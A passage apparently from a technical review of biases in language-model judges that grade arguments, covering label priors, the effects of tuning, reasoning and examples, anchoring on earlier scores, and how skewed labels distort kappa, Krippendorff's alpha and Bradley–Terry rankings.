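Researchers could distinguish hedging from a prior by asking a judge for the probability of each grade and, separately, for a single grade. Hedging would produce "medium" when the stated probabilities were split between "low" and "high". If the judge gave "medium" mainly when that grade also had the highest stated probability, hedging could not explain the surplus of "medium" grades. Jang and colleagues show that GPT-4o can report a distribution that it fails to sample from. When the prompt stated the distribution, GPT-4o described it almost exactly. On real survey questions,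 where it had to estimate the answers itself, its descriptions had an average total variation distance of 0.22 from the survey results, compared with 0.46 for answers collected one at a time. Stated probabilities for argument grades would therefore be imperfect evidence, but they would test the explanation more directly than label counts. Nobody seems to have tried this test on arguments.

### What changes after the base model

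Comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models suggest that later training concentrates answers on fewer options, but give weaker evidence that it favours high or middle grades. In Ansari's study of 15 pairs of models, the tuned version always spread its answers less evenly than the base version. When Gemma-3-4B chose random integers from 1 to 30, the total variation distance from a uniform distribution rose from 0.135 before tuning to 0.966 afterwards, when it answered 17 almost every time. The favoured number differed between models, and a model's favourite before tuning did not predict its favourite afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, favoured 17 before tuning, but afterwards it favoured 15 and rarely answered 17. If tuning affects judging in a similar way, this could help explain why tuned models often have strong label preferences but differ in which label they prefer.

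Jang and colleagues found the same concentration when they specified how often each answer should appear, and they tested whether any additional training would cause it. The distance between the requested and actual shares was 0.203 for the base version of Qwen2.5, 0.540 for the instruction-tuned version, and 0.168 for a version trained further on trillions of tokens of other material. The effect doesn't require preference training either. Tuning Mistral-7B, reportedly by having it imitate example answers, raised the distance from 0.20 to 0.45.

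OLMo-2 lets researchers follow the change in steps, because its developers released a version after each stage of training. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, used these versions, and those of a second model called Zephyr, as judges of very short stories. In one test, each judge compared a story with a copy of it whose words were in random order. The table combines their results for OLMo-2 with the distances that Jang and colleagues report:

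| OLMo-2 version | Distance from requested shares | Chose the intact story as "more creative" | Chose the intact story as "better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 | 95% | 100% |
| After imitating example answers | 0.321 | 47% | 97% |
| After preference training | 0.411 | 47% | 98% |
| After training on checkable tasks | 0.442 | 48% | 98% |

The trained OLMo-2 judges scored near 50% on creativity because they mostly answered A whichever story came first. They didn't have this problem when asked which story was better, so training had not simply made them answer A to every question. This fits the account of prior and evidence, in which a judge's preference for a label determines its answer when the question gives it little evidence. A version of Zephyr failed differently. It called the scrambled story more creative 87% of the time, and a preference for one letter could not have caused that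 because each pair appeared in both orders. Nik Khah and Bahreini think it took "creative" to mean "unusual".

When both stories were intact, their order also mattered more after training. When the question was about creativity, swapping the stories changed the probability of choosing a given story by an average of 0.15 for the base version of OLMo-2 and 0.37 for the final version. For Zephyr, the average change rose from 0.15 to 0.21.

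Stories are closer to arguments than random numbers are, but neither study covers argument quality, and the judges had only 7 billion parameters. In the broader survey by Reif and Schwartz, the effect of instruction tuning depended on the measure. If the story results carry over, a vague criterion such as dialectical quality should produce more side skew than a plain question about which argument is better. Asking both questions about the same pairs would test this.

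### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning could weaken or strengthen a label preference. A model that works through an argument before grading it may find more evidence, so its grade would depend less on its prior. But once it has written a line of reasoning, it may commit to one grade and stop giving weight to the others.

There is evidence for both effects. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that a thinking mode made judges more robust to every bias tested, including position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges and found less position bias in reasoning models and frontier models than in small, cheap ones. It measured how far A's share of wins was from 50% when the judge saw both orders. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen3-8B. But this measure misses order effects that cancel out, and the models differ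 in more than their use of reasoning.

Wang and colleagues compared the same models with and without a written explanation. On the nine-point scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's probabilities for a single response fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3 when it wrote an explanation before scoring. This made the model more certain, but not necessarily more accurate. When the researchers used the average score instead of the most likely one, the models did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 score-based comparisons.

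Whether step-by-step reasoning reduces a skew can depend on the skew's direction. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026), models predicted how people would rate videos. Qwen's ratings clustered near the middle, while Gemini's averaged 2.66, compared with 3.51 for people. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the clustering but lowered both models' ratings further.

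The closest test on arguments is the study of legal appeals described earlier, in which more reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect of order. That study included no ratings on a scale, so it can't show whether reasoning moves argument grades towards the middle or the top.

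## How examples and earlier scores in the prompt shift the labels

Some prompts already contain labels, either on solved examples or as a score from an earlier round of judging. Solved examples are meant to show what separates a weak argument from a strong one, but they also show the answer format, so a judge that has seen "medium" is less likely to reply "fairly good". Their mix of labels suggests how common each label is, and the judge can copy their scores.

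Examples that suggest how often each label occurs, and earlier scores that the model copies, change the label prior without adding evidence about the argument being judged. Ahmad and colleagues cite earlier work in which the mix of labels among the examples affected a model's output more than whether those labels were correct.

### Majority-label and recency effects

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways that the examples in a prompt bias GPT-3's labels. Majority-label bias is the tendency to repeat the most common label among the examples, and recency bias is the tendency to repeat the labels nearest the end of the prompt. The researchers showed a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews, then asked it to classify a set of reviews that was half positive and half negative. When most of the examples had one label, the model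 strongly favoured that label. When two positive examples came before two negative ones, it favoured "negative". The last label outweighed the majority when three positive examples came before a negative one, and the model called nearly 90% of the reviews negative.

Changing only the order of four examples in the prompt could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. Even when accuracy was low, the model could often distinguish good reviews from bad ones. For one prompt that produced too many positive answers, raising the probability threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 brought accuracy to 94%, as would be expected if the prompt had shifted the model's prior toward "positive".

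Later studies found the same effects, though often weaker. In *BiasICL* (2025), the rate at which models diagnosed a condition from medical images rose nearly linearly as more of the examples showed it. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open-weight models, repeated the film-review test with four examples and found a smaller majority-label effect in larger and instruction-tuned models. Examples can also reverse a preference. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, llama-30B avoided option C without examples and favoured it with five.

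Yoshida (2024), in *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-Shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, tested how the choice and order of examples affect grades. Three versions of GPT-3.5 and three of GPT-4 scored 72 TOEFL essays, using prompts with every possible sequence of one to three examples graded high, medium or low. The last example affected the scores most. By the published coefficients, ending the same mix of three examples with a high grade instead of a low one raised scores on a five-point scale by about 0.38 points for the January 2024 GPT-3.5 and about 0.06 points for the June 2023 GPT-4.

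The number of examples with each grade had less influence, and in the January 2024 GPT-3.5, more low-graded examples went with slightly higher scores. This looks more like a contrast effect, in which an essay seems better next to weak ones, than majority-label bias, which is how Yoshida classifies it. GPT-3 did the opposite with film reviews, favoring the label that was more common in the examples.

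Ahmad and colleagues found a much larger effect in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, which judged whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable. They kept 200 answers per dataset fixed and changed only the judge's four examples:

| Examples | Accepted, first dataset | Accepted, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| One "yes", three "no" | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two of each, first set | 55.5% | 61.5% |
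| Two of each, second set | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| Three "yes", one "no" | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

With three "yes" examples, the judge wrongly accepted 66 answers in the first dataset and wrongly rejected 7. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards "yes" and that extra "no" examples only cancelled this. The acceptance rates give little support for that explanation, since with balanced prompts the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than humans did on the first dataset. The evidence for a one-way effect is also weak. Only one set of examples had more "yes" than "no" labels, and it had a different mix of question types. The researchers also did not vary the order of examples within a set, so the last label may have contributed to the effect.

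### GPT-3.5 and the scores of its examples

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Interaction for Argument Post Quality Assessment*, provide the most direct evidence on arguments. They tested two GPT-3.5 models, ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and the older Davinci-003, on the test portion of IBM-Rank-30k, which has 6,315 arguments on 15 topics. Each prompt began with example arguments and their scores. Prompts with three examples used scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and prompts with ten used scores from 0.1 to 1 in steps of about 0.1. ChatGPT also received prompts with 20 and 30 examples.

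The models either scored arguments or chose the better of two. For the comparisons, the researchers drew 2,000 pairs whose human scores differed by less than 0.25, 2,000 that differed by 0.25 to 0.5, and 2,000 that differed by more. They ran everything five times and used the average score or the majority verdict. The table also includes RoBERTa, a much smaller language model that they trained on 20,974 scored arguments.

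| Judge | Examples | Correlation with human scores | Correct, gap below 0.25 | Correct, gap 0.25–0.5 | Correct, gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3 | 0.13 | 53.20% | 65.95% | 76.25% |
| ChatGPT | 10 | 0.12 | 48.80% | 59.00% | 78.30% |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 0.11 | 49.35% | 52.40% | 68.20% |
| ChatGPT | 30 | 0.09 | 48.40% | 52.65% | 69.90% |
| Davinci-003 | 3 | 0.10 | 54.20% | 66.85% | 73.80% |
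| RoBERTa | Trained | 0.53 | 63.15% | 75.85% | 88.35% |

These correlations are for arguments scored one at a time. Scoring ten arguments together raised ChatGPT's correlation to 0.19, which is the best result for either GPT-3.5 model but still below the 0.21 from ranking the arguments by length alone.

More examples generally made ChatGPT worse at judging arguments. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied too heavily on the example scores. As the number of examples grew, the models increasingly repeated the examples' scores, and even their text, instead of judging the new argument. Davinci-003's scores were close to the examples' even with only three examples. To test the effect of example scores, the researchers had both models score 1,000 arguments with example scores of 1, 0.6 and 0.1, and again with 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The change clearly altered Davinci-003's score distribution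 and had less effect on ChatGPT's.

Copying is a plausible reason for the weak correlations, but the paper doesn't report how often it happened. It also doesn't report how often the models chose the first or second argument in a pair, so a bias toward one position could explain some of the accuracy near 50%. Some of the close pairs may be hard to judge, since even RoBERTa got only 63% of them right. Every prompt included examples, so the study can't show whether three examples were better than none.

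RoBERTa also skewed toward high scores, giving nearly 50% of the arguments a score of 0.9 or higher when only about 34% had such a score in the data. This skew could not have come from a prompt or its examples, so the problem is not limited to prompted models. One possible cause is that the test topics did not appear in the training data. Wang and colleagues reduced this share to about 36% by also training the model to represent mid-quality arguments as similar to each other and different from the best and worst. The model's correlation with human scores rose from 0.53 to 0.56.

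### Four examples that brought scores closer to people's

Examples had a better effect on ratings of news summaries in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025). Three experts had scored 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 for fluency, consistency with the article, coherence and relevance, and 88% of their fluency scores were 5s. Without examples, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave 1% of the summaries a 5 for fluency and 54% a 3. With four randomly chosen examples, it gave 68% a 5 and 7% a 3.

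The table shows the total variation distance from the experts' scores, calculated from the published label shares, first without examples and then with four.

| Judge | Fluency | Consistency | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.87 → 0.22 | 0.54 → 0.15 | 0.41 → 0.24 | 0.58 → 0.31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.88 → 0.28 | 0.73 → 0.18 | 0.38 → 0.26 | 0.52 → 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 → 0.31 | 0.56 → 0.25 | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.59 → 0.15 |
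| GPT-4o-mini | 0.87 → 0.25 | 0.61 → 0.14 | 0.29 → 0.37 | 0.27 → 0.16 |

The distance fell in 14 of the 16 cases. It rose slightly for the two GPT-4o models on coherence, where the examples moved many scores from 3 to 4 although the experts gave more 3s than 4s. These increases may be due to chance, because Calderon and colleagues ran the prompts with examples on at most 300 items per dataset.

The largest improvements were for fluency and consistency, where nearly nine in ten expert scores were 5s. Four examples drawn at random from these will all be 5s about 60% of the time. The models may therefore have learned mainly that 5 was the usual score, in which case majority-label bias improved the results. A closer match between the totals doesn't show that the models became better at telling fluent summaries from clumsy ones.

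Correlations with the experts also rose, from 0.47 to 0.60 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. But these correlations combine all four qualities, so a model could raise its correlation just by learning that fluency usually gets higher scores than coherence.

The examples were less reliable on other material. Across five datasets and the same four models, they raised accuracy or correlation in 14 of 20 cases. When GPT-4o assessed replies to questions from LGBTQ+ teenagers, the examples lowered its accuracy from 65% to 55%. In pairwise comparisons of chatbot conversations, accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points in either direction.

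### Earlier scores left in the prompt

A score can also influence a judge when it isn't meant as an example. If a text fails a quality check and its writer revises it, the software may send the old score to the judge along with the new version. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such a score in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number seen beforehand, even an irrelevant one.

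The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts of moderate to good quality: five summaries, five code reviews, five pieces of creative writing and five answers to factual questions. Eight judges scored the texts from 0 to 5 under three conditions. The first prompt had no information about earlier attempts. The second described the text as a revision. The third also gave the number of the attempt and a "prior score", which the researchers had drawn at random from 0 to just under 4, the threshold for acceptance. The text never changed, so an independent judge should have given the same average score in all three conditions. The researchers ran each combination of judge, text and condition 100 times at each of four temperatures, which produced 185,271 usable scores.

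The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.19 |

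The fall was statistically significant for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B. The two increases in acceptance could be due to chance. Code reviews were the least affected, with an average drop of 0.05 points, compared with about 0.3 for the other kinds of text.

The size of the earlier score sometimes made little difference. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when told the piece was a revision, and 4.36 when also shown an attempt number and an earlier score. The result was nearly the same whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. Simple copying would have produced lower scores after a 1.0, so the model may have treated any failing score as a sign of a flaw. But on one of the summaries, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27 points.

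The third prompt added both an attempt number and a score, so the experiment can't separate their effects. All the earlier scores were failing, so it also can't show whether a high score would have made the judges more generous.

Showing a model an old label also pulled its choice of category towards that label. Kapetanovic and colleagues used 441 business messages that people had classified as compliant, drifting or prohibited. When GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 messages that another model had misclassified, it corrected 21.62% of them without seeing the old label and 11.26% when the prompt included it. For the 219 messages the other model had classified correctly, the researchers supplied a wrong label, and GPT-4.1 switched to it in 10.18% of the cases it had previously got right.

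Telling the judge to ignore the history helped in one test but not in the other. In the message test, the warning removed the average loss of accuracy, though GPT-4.1 still switched to the wrong label in 4.29% of the cases it had got right. Scores for the summary fell by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63 points, while leaving the old score out of the prompt avoids the problem.

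*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) reports much larger figures, but they are harder to interpret. Three judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, rated a program's decision on whether two database entries described the same thing. Reversing the decision in the prompt moved the rating by more than 2 points out of 10 in 53% to 99% of pairs. But the judges' task was to rate that decision, so a good judge should change its rating when a correct decision becomes a wrong one.

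No one seems to have run the anchoring test on argument grades. The test would matter most for a judge that grades many arguments in one conversation, because its earlier grades stay in the prompt.

### Choosing the examples

Three to eight examples are a reasonable starting point. Reif and Schwartz found little further reduction in label bias beyond eight, and ChatGPT's argument scores were already getting worse at ten. Adding examples also doesn't remove bias that comes from the texts' vocabulary. On three sets of tweets with that problem, Fei and colleagues found that GPT-3's macro-F1 score averaged 51.5 without examples, 47.4 with eight and 48.0 with sixteen. These results come from models of 2023 or earlier, and current models may perform better with long lists of examples.

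If the researcher knows the human label shares, examples in the same proportions can bring the judge's totals closer to those shares, as the fluency scores suggest. If the shares are unknown, an equal number of each label is safer. Four random examples often provide neither mix. With three equally common grades, they leave out at least one grade 56% of the time, and with two equally common labels, they split unevenly 62.5% of the time. Even an equal mix can shift the labels, as when Mistral-7B switched from ties to B's on logical quality after seeing one example of each label.

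The order of the examples should vary so that each label comes last equally often. Averaging the results over several orders then cancels much of the recency effect, but only if the researcher uses the same orders for every argument. Otherwise, an argument may get a higher grade just because its prompt ended with a high-graded example.

There is less research on how far apart the example scores should be. In a pilot with 200 essays, Yoshida tested GPT-3.5 with three sets of example scores: 4, 3 and 2; 4.5, 3 and 1.5; and 5, 3 and 1. The model agreed best with the experts when the example scores were closest together. That result may not hold for tasks that use the whole scale, because Yoshida reduced the model's scores to high, medium and low before comparing them. Evenly spaced examples can also misrepresent how scores are distributed in the data. In Wang and colleagues' ten-example prompt,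 only about two of the examples scored 0.9 or higher, compared with 34% of the arguments in the data.

Even a carefully chosen example needs checking against other draws. When Ahmad and colleagues used a single example, the acceptance rate on one dataset ranged from 53% to 71% depending on which example they drew. Some of that range may come from the answers, because the model that wrote them saw the same example. Ahmad and colleagues recommend averaging over at least four draws and including a prompt without examples for comparison. In Yoshida's study, the January 2024 version of GPT-4 agreed most with the experts when it had no examples.

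## What skewed labels do to agreement, scores and rankings

Researchers usually combine a judge's labels by counting how many match the human labels, averaging them into scores, or turning them into a ranking. A skew in the labels can badly distort one of these results but barely change another.

### How ties and side preferences change a ranking

Under the Bradley–Terry model, argument *i* beats argument *j* with probability γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ), where γ is an argument's strength. An argument of strength 4 should therefore beat one of strength 2 in two thirds of comparisons. The software looks for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. Only the ratios between strengths affect these probabilities.

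The formula does not allow for ties. Gienapp and colleagues extended the model to include them. Ocampo and colleagues used a shortcut and entered each tie as two comparisons, one won by each argument, which gives a tie twice the weight of a clear verdict.

In this invented example, three arguments, X, Y and Z, have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, and a judge compares each pair 75 times. A biased judge gives the answer it is biased towards in 60 comparisons and judges by quality in the other 15. The table shows the wins for each pair, with ties entered as in the shortcut, and the strengths the model would infer.

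| Judge | X–Y | X–Z | Y–Z | Strengths X : Y : Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 50–25 | 60–15 | 50–25 | 4 : 2 : 1 |
| Favours ties | 70–65 | 72–63 | 70–65 | 1.15 : 1.07 : 1 |
| Favours the second place, better argument always first | 10–65 | 12–63 | 10–65 | 0.08 : 0.28 : 1 |
| Favours the second place, better argument always second | 70–5 | 72–3 | 70–5 | 89 : 9.5 : 1 |
| Favours the second place, 75 comparisons in each order | 80–70 | 84–66 | 80–70 | 1.28 : 1.13 : 1 |

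Extra ties pull the strengths together because each one adds a win to both sides. The order stays the same here because the extra ties are spread equally across all three pairs. With fewer comparisons, the order could easily change by chance, since only a fifth of the verdicts carry information about quality.

A preference for the argument in one position, first or second, adds wins that depend on where each argument appears. This can reverse the ranking or exaggerate the gaps between arguments, and readers can't tell which has happened from the estimated strengths alone. When each pair appears equally often in both orders, the extra wins cancel and the bias instead narrows the gaps, as ties do.

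The model can also account for which argument comes first. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to a statistics package, describes an optional "home advantage" term, which here would multiply the first argument's strength by a constant. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) provides a way to fit extended versions of the model. In the example where the better argument always comes first, the home advantage term would restore the correct ranking, with strengths of 1.53, 1.24 and 1, but the gaps between them would still be too small.

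### Low agreement and a better ranking

Each argument in Webis-ArgQuality-20 appears in about 22 pairs. Ocampo and colleagues ranked the arguments from each model's verdicts and compared that ranking with the one from human verdicts. The table gives averages over logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. The correlation is Pearson's *r* between the Bradley–Terry scores from the model's verdicts and those from human verdicts.

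| Judge | Prompt | Agreement with people on pairs | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | Few-shot | 52.93% | 0.473 |
| Always A | – | 46.87% | 0.103 |
| Mistral-22B | Zero-shot | 42.90% | −0.086 |
| Olmo2-32B | Zero-shot | 42.41% | 0.402 |
| Mistral-7B | Few-shot | 39.49% | 0.082 |
| Random labels | – | 35.83% | −0.021 |
| Mistral-7B | Zero-shot | 26.88% | 0.232 |

Mistral-7B without examples agreed with people less often than random labels did, but it produced a better ranking than Mistral-22B, which agreed with people far more often. Choosing between the two by agreement would therefore select the model with the worse ranking. Olmo2-32B and Mistral-22B had almost the same agreement, but only Olmo2-32B's ranking resembled the human one.

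The label shares explain most of this. Mistral-7B called about 69% of pairs a tie, and nearly all of those labels counted as errors because people seldom chose a tie. But a wrong tie does little harm to a ranking, and the model still picked a winner in about seven comparisons per argument. Those choices carried some information, since the model's ranking also correlated at 0.521 with Llama-70B's, although the two models gave the same label on only 26.32% of pairs.

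Mistral-22B answered B about 90% of the time. People chose B in roughly 41% of pairs, so answering B almost every time is enough for respectable agreement with them. But with such a skewed model, an argument's rank depends mainly on how often it appeared as Argument B. Solved examples similarly skewed Mistral-7B, replacing most of its ties on logical and rhetorical quality with a preference for one side, so its agreement rose while the correlation fell.

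Mistral-22B's correlation of −0.086 is close to what a judge would get by always answering B, so the negative sign doesn't mean that the model selects for bad arguments. A judge that always answers A gets 0.103, presumably because the arguments that came first more often also had slightly higher human scores. Reversing every verdict reverses the ranking, so always answering B would give about −0.10.

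### Cohen's kappa and the published values

Cohen's kappa is meant to remove the agreement that two raters would reach by their label frequencies alone. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

> κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

*p*ₑ is the product of the two raters' shares for each label, summed over all labels. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

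A rater who always says A must have a kappa of 0, because the rater's observed agreement with people and the agreement expected by chance both equal the share of items that people label A. However, Ocampo and colleagues list a kappa of 0.442 for this baseline on logical quality, and 0.288 for random labels, which should also be near 0. Their best judge, Llama-70B with a few-shot prompt, is listed at 0.493.

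The published label shares allow a check. On logical quality, Llama-70B agreed with people on 53.00% of pairs, so

> *p*ₑ = 0.6474 × 0.4460 + 0.3142 × 0.4099 + 0.0383 × 0.1441 ≈ 0.423
>
> κ ≈ (0.530 − 0.423)/(1 − 0.423) ≈ 0.19

The listed value would be right only if chance agreement were about 7%. That is the level expected with fourteen equally common labels, but this task has three labels.

The recalculated figure is only approximate, because the published agreement rates also contain errors. The baseline that always answers A should agree with people on 44.60% of pairs, the share in which people chose A, but its listed agreement is 48.28%. Random labels should match people on a third of pairs, but the listed figure is 35.64%. If Llama-70B's agreement is also 3.7 points too high, its kappa falls to about 0.12. Either way, the "moderate" agreement that Ocampo and colleagues report is probably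 slight. This error doesn't affect the correlations between rankings, which don't depend on kappa.

Ocampo and colleagues noticed that Olmo2-7B and Mistral-22B had moderate kappas but useless rankings. They attribute this to both models favouring B, which is the right answer about 40% of the time. That preference explains the raw agreement but not the kappas, because kappa subtracts the agreement expected from label frequencies alone.

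A correct kappa would not have shown which ranking was better either. Estimated from the average shares and agreement rates, zero-shot kappa is about 0.04 for Mistral-7B and 0.06 for Mistral-22B, a difference well within the error of these estimates. Ordinary kappa treats a tie as being as wrong as a vote for the weaker argument. A weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, would suit these labels better because a tie lies between A and B.

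### When kappa is low despite high agreement

Kappa can also make agreement look too low. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compares the stage at which commercial recommendations from OpenAI and Anthropic models failed in 7,763 cases. The stages matched in 95.1% of cases, but kappa is only 0.29 because over 96% of the failures in each group were at stage 1, and chance alone would produce 93.0% agreement. With so few failures at other stages, even a small share of mismatches lowers kappa a lot.

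Researchers deal with this in different ways. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside chance-corrected measures because judges in safety tests sometimes answer "no" almost every time. Zhao and colleagues report PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead of kappa because their validation sets are deliberately skewed. PABAK sets chance agreement at what it would be if all labels were equally common, which is one third for three labels. AC1 estimates chance agreement from each label's average share across the two raters, and the estimate falls as one label becomes more dominant.

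PABAK and AC1 are both risky for testing whether a judge has label bias, because they can give credit for a constant answer, while kappa reliably scores it at zero. With the human shares for logical quality, a judge that always answers A scores 0.17 on PABAK and 0.29 on AC1. Llama-70B's AC1 is only slightly higher, at 0.35.

Newer models have the same gap between agreement and kappa, but chance agreement explains only part of it. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 judges on chatbot answers from MT-Bench and found a gap of at least 33.8 percentage points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.511. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement of about a third, but 84.9% agreement with that much chance would give a kappa of 0.77. The agreement figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes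 them, so much of the gap may come from ties the judges missed.

### Repeating an answer is not the same as being right

Krippendorff's alpha extends chance-corrected agreement to any number of raters, to missing ratings and to ordered scales:

> α = 1 − observed disagreement/disagreement expected by chance

Researchers often use alpha to measure agreement between repeated runs of one model. When PaLM 2 gave grades without explanations, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues found an alpha of 0.98 across its runs with the expert prompt and 0.99 with the novice prompt. With explanations, alpha fell to 0.78 and 0.76, respectively. For GPT-3.5's runs, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.78. It was only 0.40 among the three human experts and 0.37 among the students.

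These figures show that PaLM 2 grades consistently, but not that it grades well. To compare the models with people, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues kept only arguments on which all three experts, or all three students, had given the same grade. Even on these clearer cases, PaLM 2's alpha with people did not exceed 0.71 on any dimension. On global sufficiency, which concerns answering counterarguments, it disagreed with the students more than expected by chance, although its own runs without explanations agreed with one another at 0.96 or higher.

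Mistral-7B is a clearer case, with an alpha of 1.00 across three runs for every prompt, including one with which it agreed with people on 22.39% of pairs. *Reliability without Validity* found that later models could also be consistent but biased. Qwen3-8B had the highest test–retest reliability of the 16 judges tested for it, at 0.992, and also the strongest preference for one position. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and the second-strongest preference.

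Skew can also hide instability. Ocampo and colleagues call their models' predictions stable because the three runs gave three different labels on at most 7.75% of pairs. But Mistral-22B's alpha was only 0.11 to 0.16. Two of its runs usually matched because both gave the label B, and alpha discounts agreement that would be expected by chance when one label is so common.

### Adding a model to a panel of experts

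Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also added model ratings to the three experts' ratings and recalculated alpha, treating each run as another annotator. PaLM 2's results were the same with both prompts. The table shows GPT-3.5's results with the novice prompt.

| Model ratings added | Alpha with PaLM 2 | Alpha with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
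| 4 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The paper concludes that a strong model can significantly improve agreement among annotators. But adding the first rating from either model lowered alpha, which suggests otherwise. If alpha is roughly the average agreement over all pairs of raters, PaLM 2 agreed with the experts at about 0.34 and GPT-3.5 at about 0.20, both lower than the experts' agreement with one another.

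The later gains come largely from agreement between the model's own runs. Three experts and five runs make 28 pairs of raters: 3 of two experts, 15 of an expert and a run, and 10 of two runs. If the model repeated its grades exactly in every run, but those grades were unrelated to the experts', the average agreement across pairs would be (3 × 0.40 + 15 × 0 + 10 × 1)/28, or 0.40. Adding five such runs would therefore leave alpha unchanged, and adding ten would raise it to about 0.59.

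Mirzakhmedova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that repeated runs of a model behave like different annotators, and that the high agreement between runs may be evidence that they don't. It is better to treat a model's repeated ratings as one rater's and to report the model's agreement with the experts separately.

### What survives a compressed scale

A judge with a middle-label skew may still put arguments in the right order. Suppose its average score for an argument is always halfway between the true grade and 3 on a five-point scale:

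> *s*′ = 3 + ½(*s* − 3)

True grades of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 become 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4. The order is intact, so the judge can still pick the best argument or the top tenth. Other uses fail:

- **Averages.** Two sets of arguments with true means of 4.4 and 3.4 get 3.7 and 3.2, so half the difference disappears.
- **Cut-offs.** If an argument needs a 4 to pass, only those that deserve a 5 will get through.
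- **Comparisons across judges.** A 3.5 from this judge means the same as a 4 from an accurate one.

On the school essays described earlier, GPT-OSS with 120 billion parameters gave scores about 1.1 points lower than the 70-billion-parameter Llama did with the same short prompt. A school whose essays went to GPT-OSS would therefore look much worse than an equally good school whose essays went to Llama. Comparisons between dimensions can also mislead. The same Llama model scored learners' grammar much more harshly than their cohesion, so its scores would exaggerate how weak the grammar was.

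Skewed labels preserve the ranking of arguments only where the labels still differ. A judge that must answer in whole grades gives the same grade to arguments of similar quality, and no later rescaling can separate them. In *ArgBench*, 83% of Mistral-22b's grades were in the middle. A three-grade judge with that skew can rank at most 30% of pairs, compared with 67% if its grades are evenly split. The ranking also becomes unreliable if the skew varies between arguments, for example because the judge gives lower grades to arguments that use the vocabulary of a particular debate.

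Neither correlations nor the error figures that Ocampo and colleagues publish for their rankings show compression. Correlations stay the same when scores shift or shrink evenly. The published root-mean-square errors equal √(2(1 − *r*)) almost exactly, which is what happens when both sets of scores are first rescaled to the same mean and spread. For instance, Llama-70B's *r* of 0.473 gives 1.027, the published error. This rescaling removes any narrowing caused by extra ties before the scores are compared.

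### When judge scores can identify the true ranking

The aim is often to rank groups, such as debaters or the models that wrote the arguments, by the average quality of their work. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, asked when a judge's labels are enough to do this without human grades. They assumed unlimited data, so that only the judge's errors, and not chance, could affect the ranking.

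With two grades, a single imperfect judge can be enough. Suppose it calls 90% of acceptable arguments "acceptable", but also 70% of unacceptable ones. For any group,

> share called acceptable = 0.70 + (0.90 − 0.70) × true share

The judge accepts 82% of the arguments from a group in which 60% are acceptable, and 78% from a group in which 40% are. Both figures are far too high and too close together, but the order is right. The proof requires the judge to do better than chance and to have the same error rates for every group. If models judge one another and may favour their own work, the ranking can still be recovered with at least two judges and four groups, provided each judge treats all work other than its own alike.

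With three or more grades, this guarantee disappears. Take two invented groups of arguments:

| | Low | Medium | High | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group P, labels from the judge | 10% | 80% | 10% | 2.00 |
| Group Q, labels from the judge | 35% | 40% | 25% | 1.90 |
| Group P, if half of the high arguments were called medium | 10% | 70% | 20% | 2.10 |
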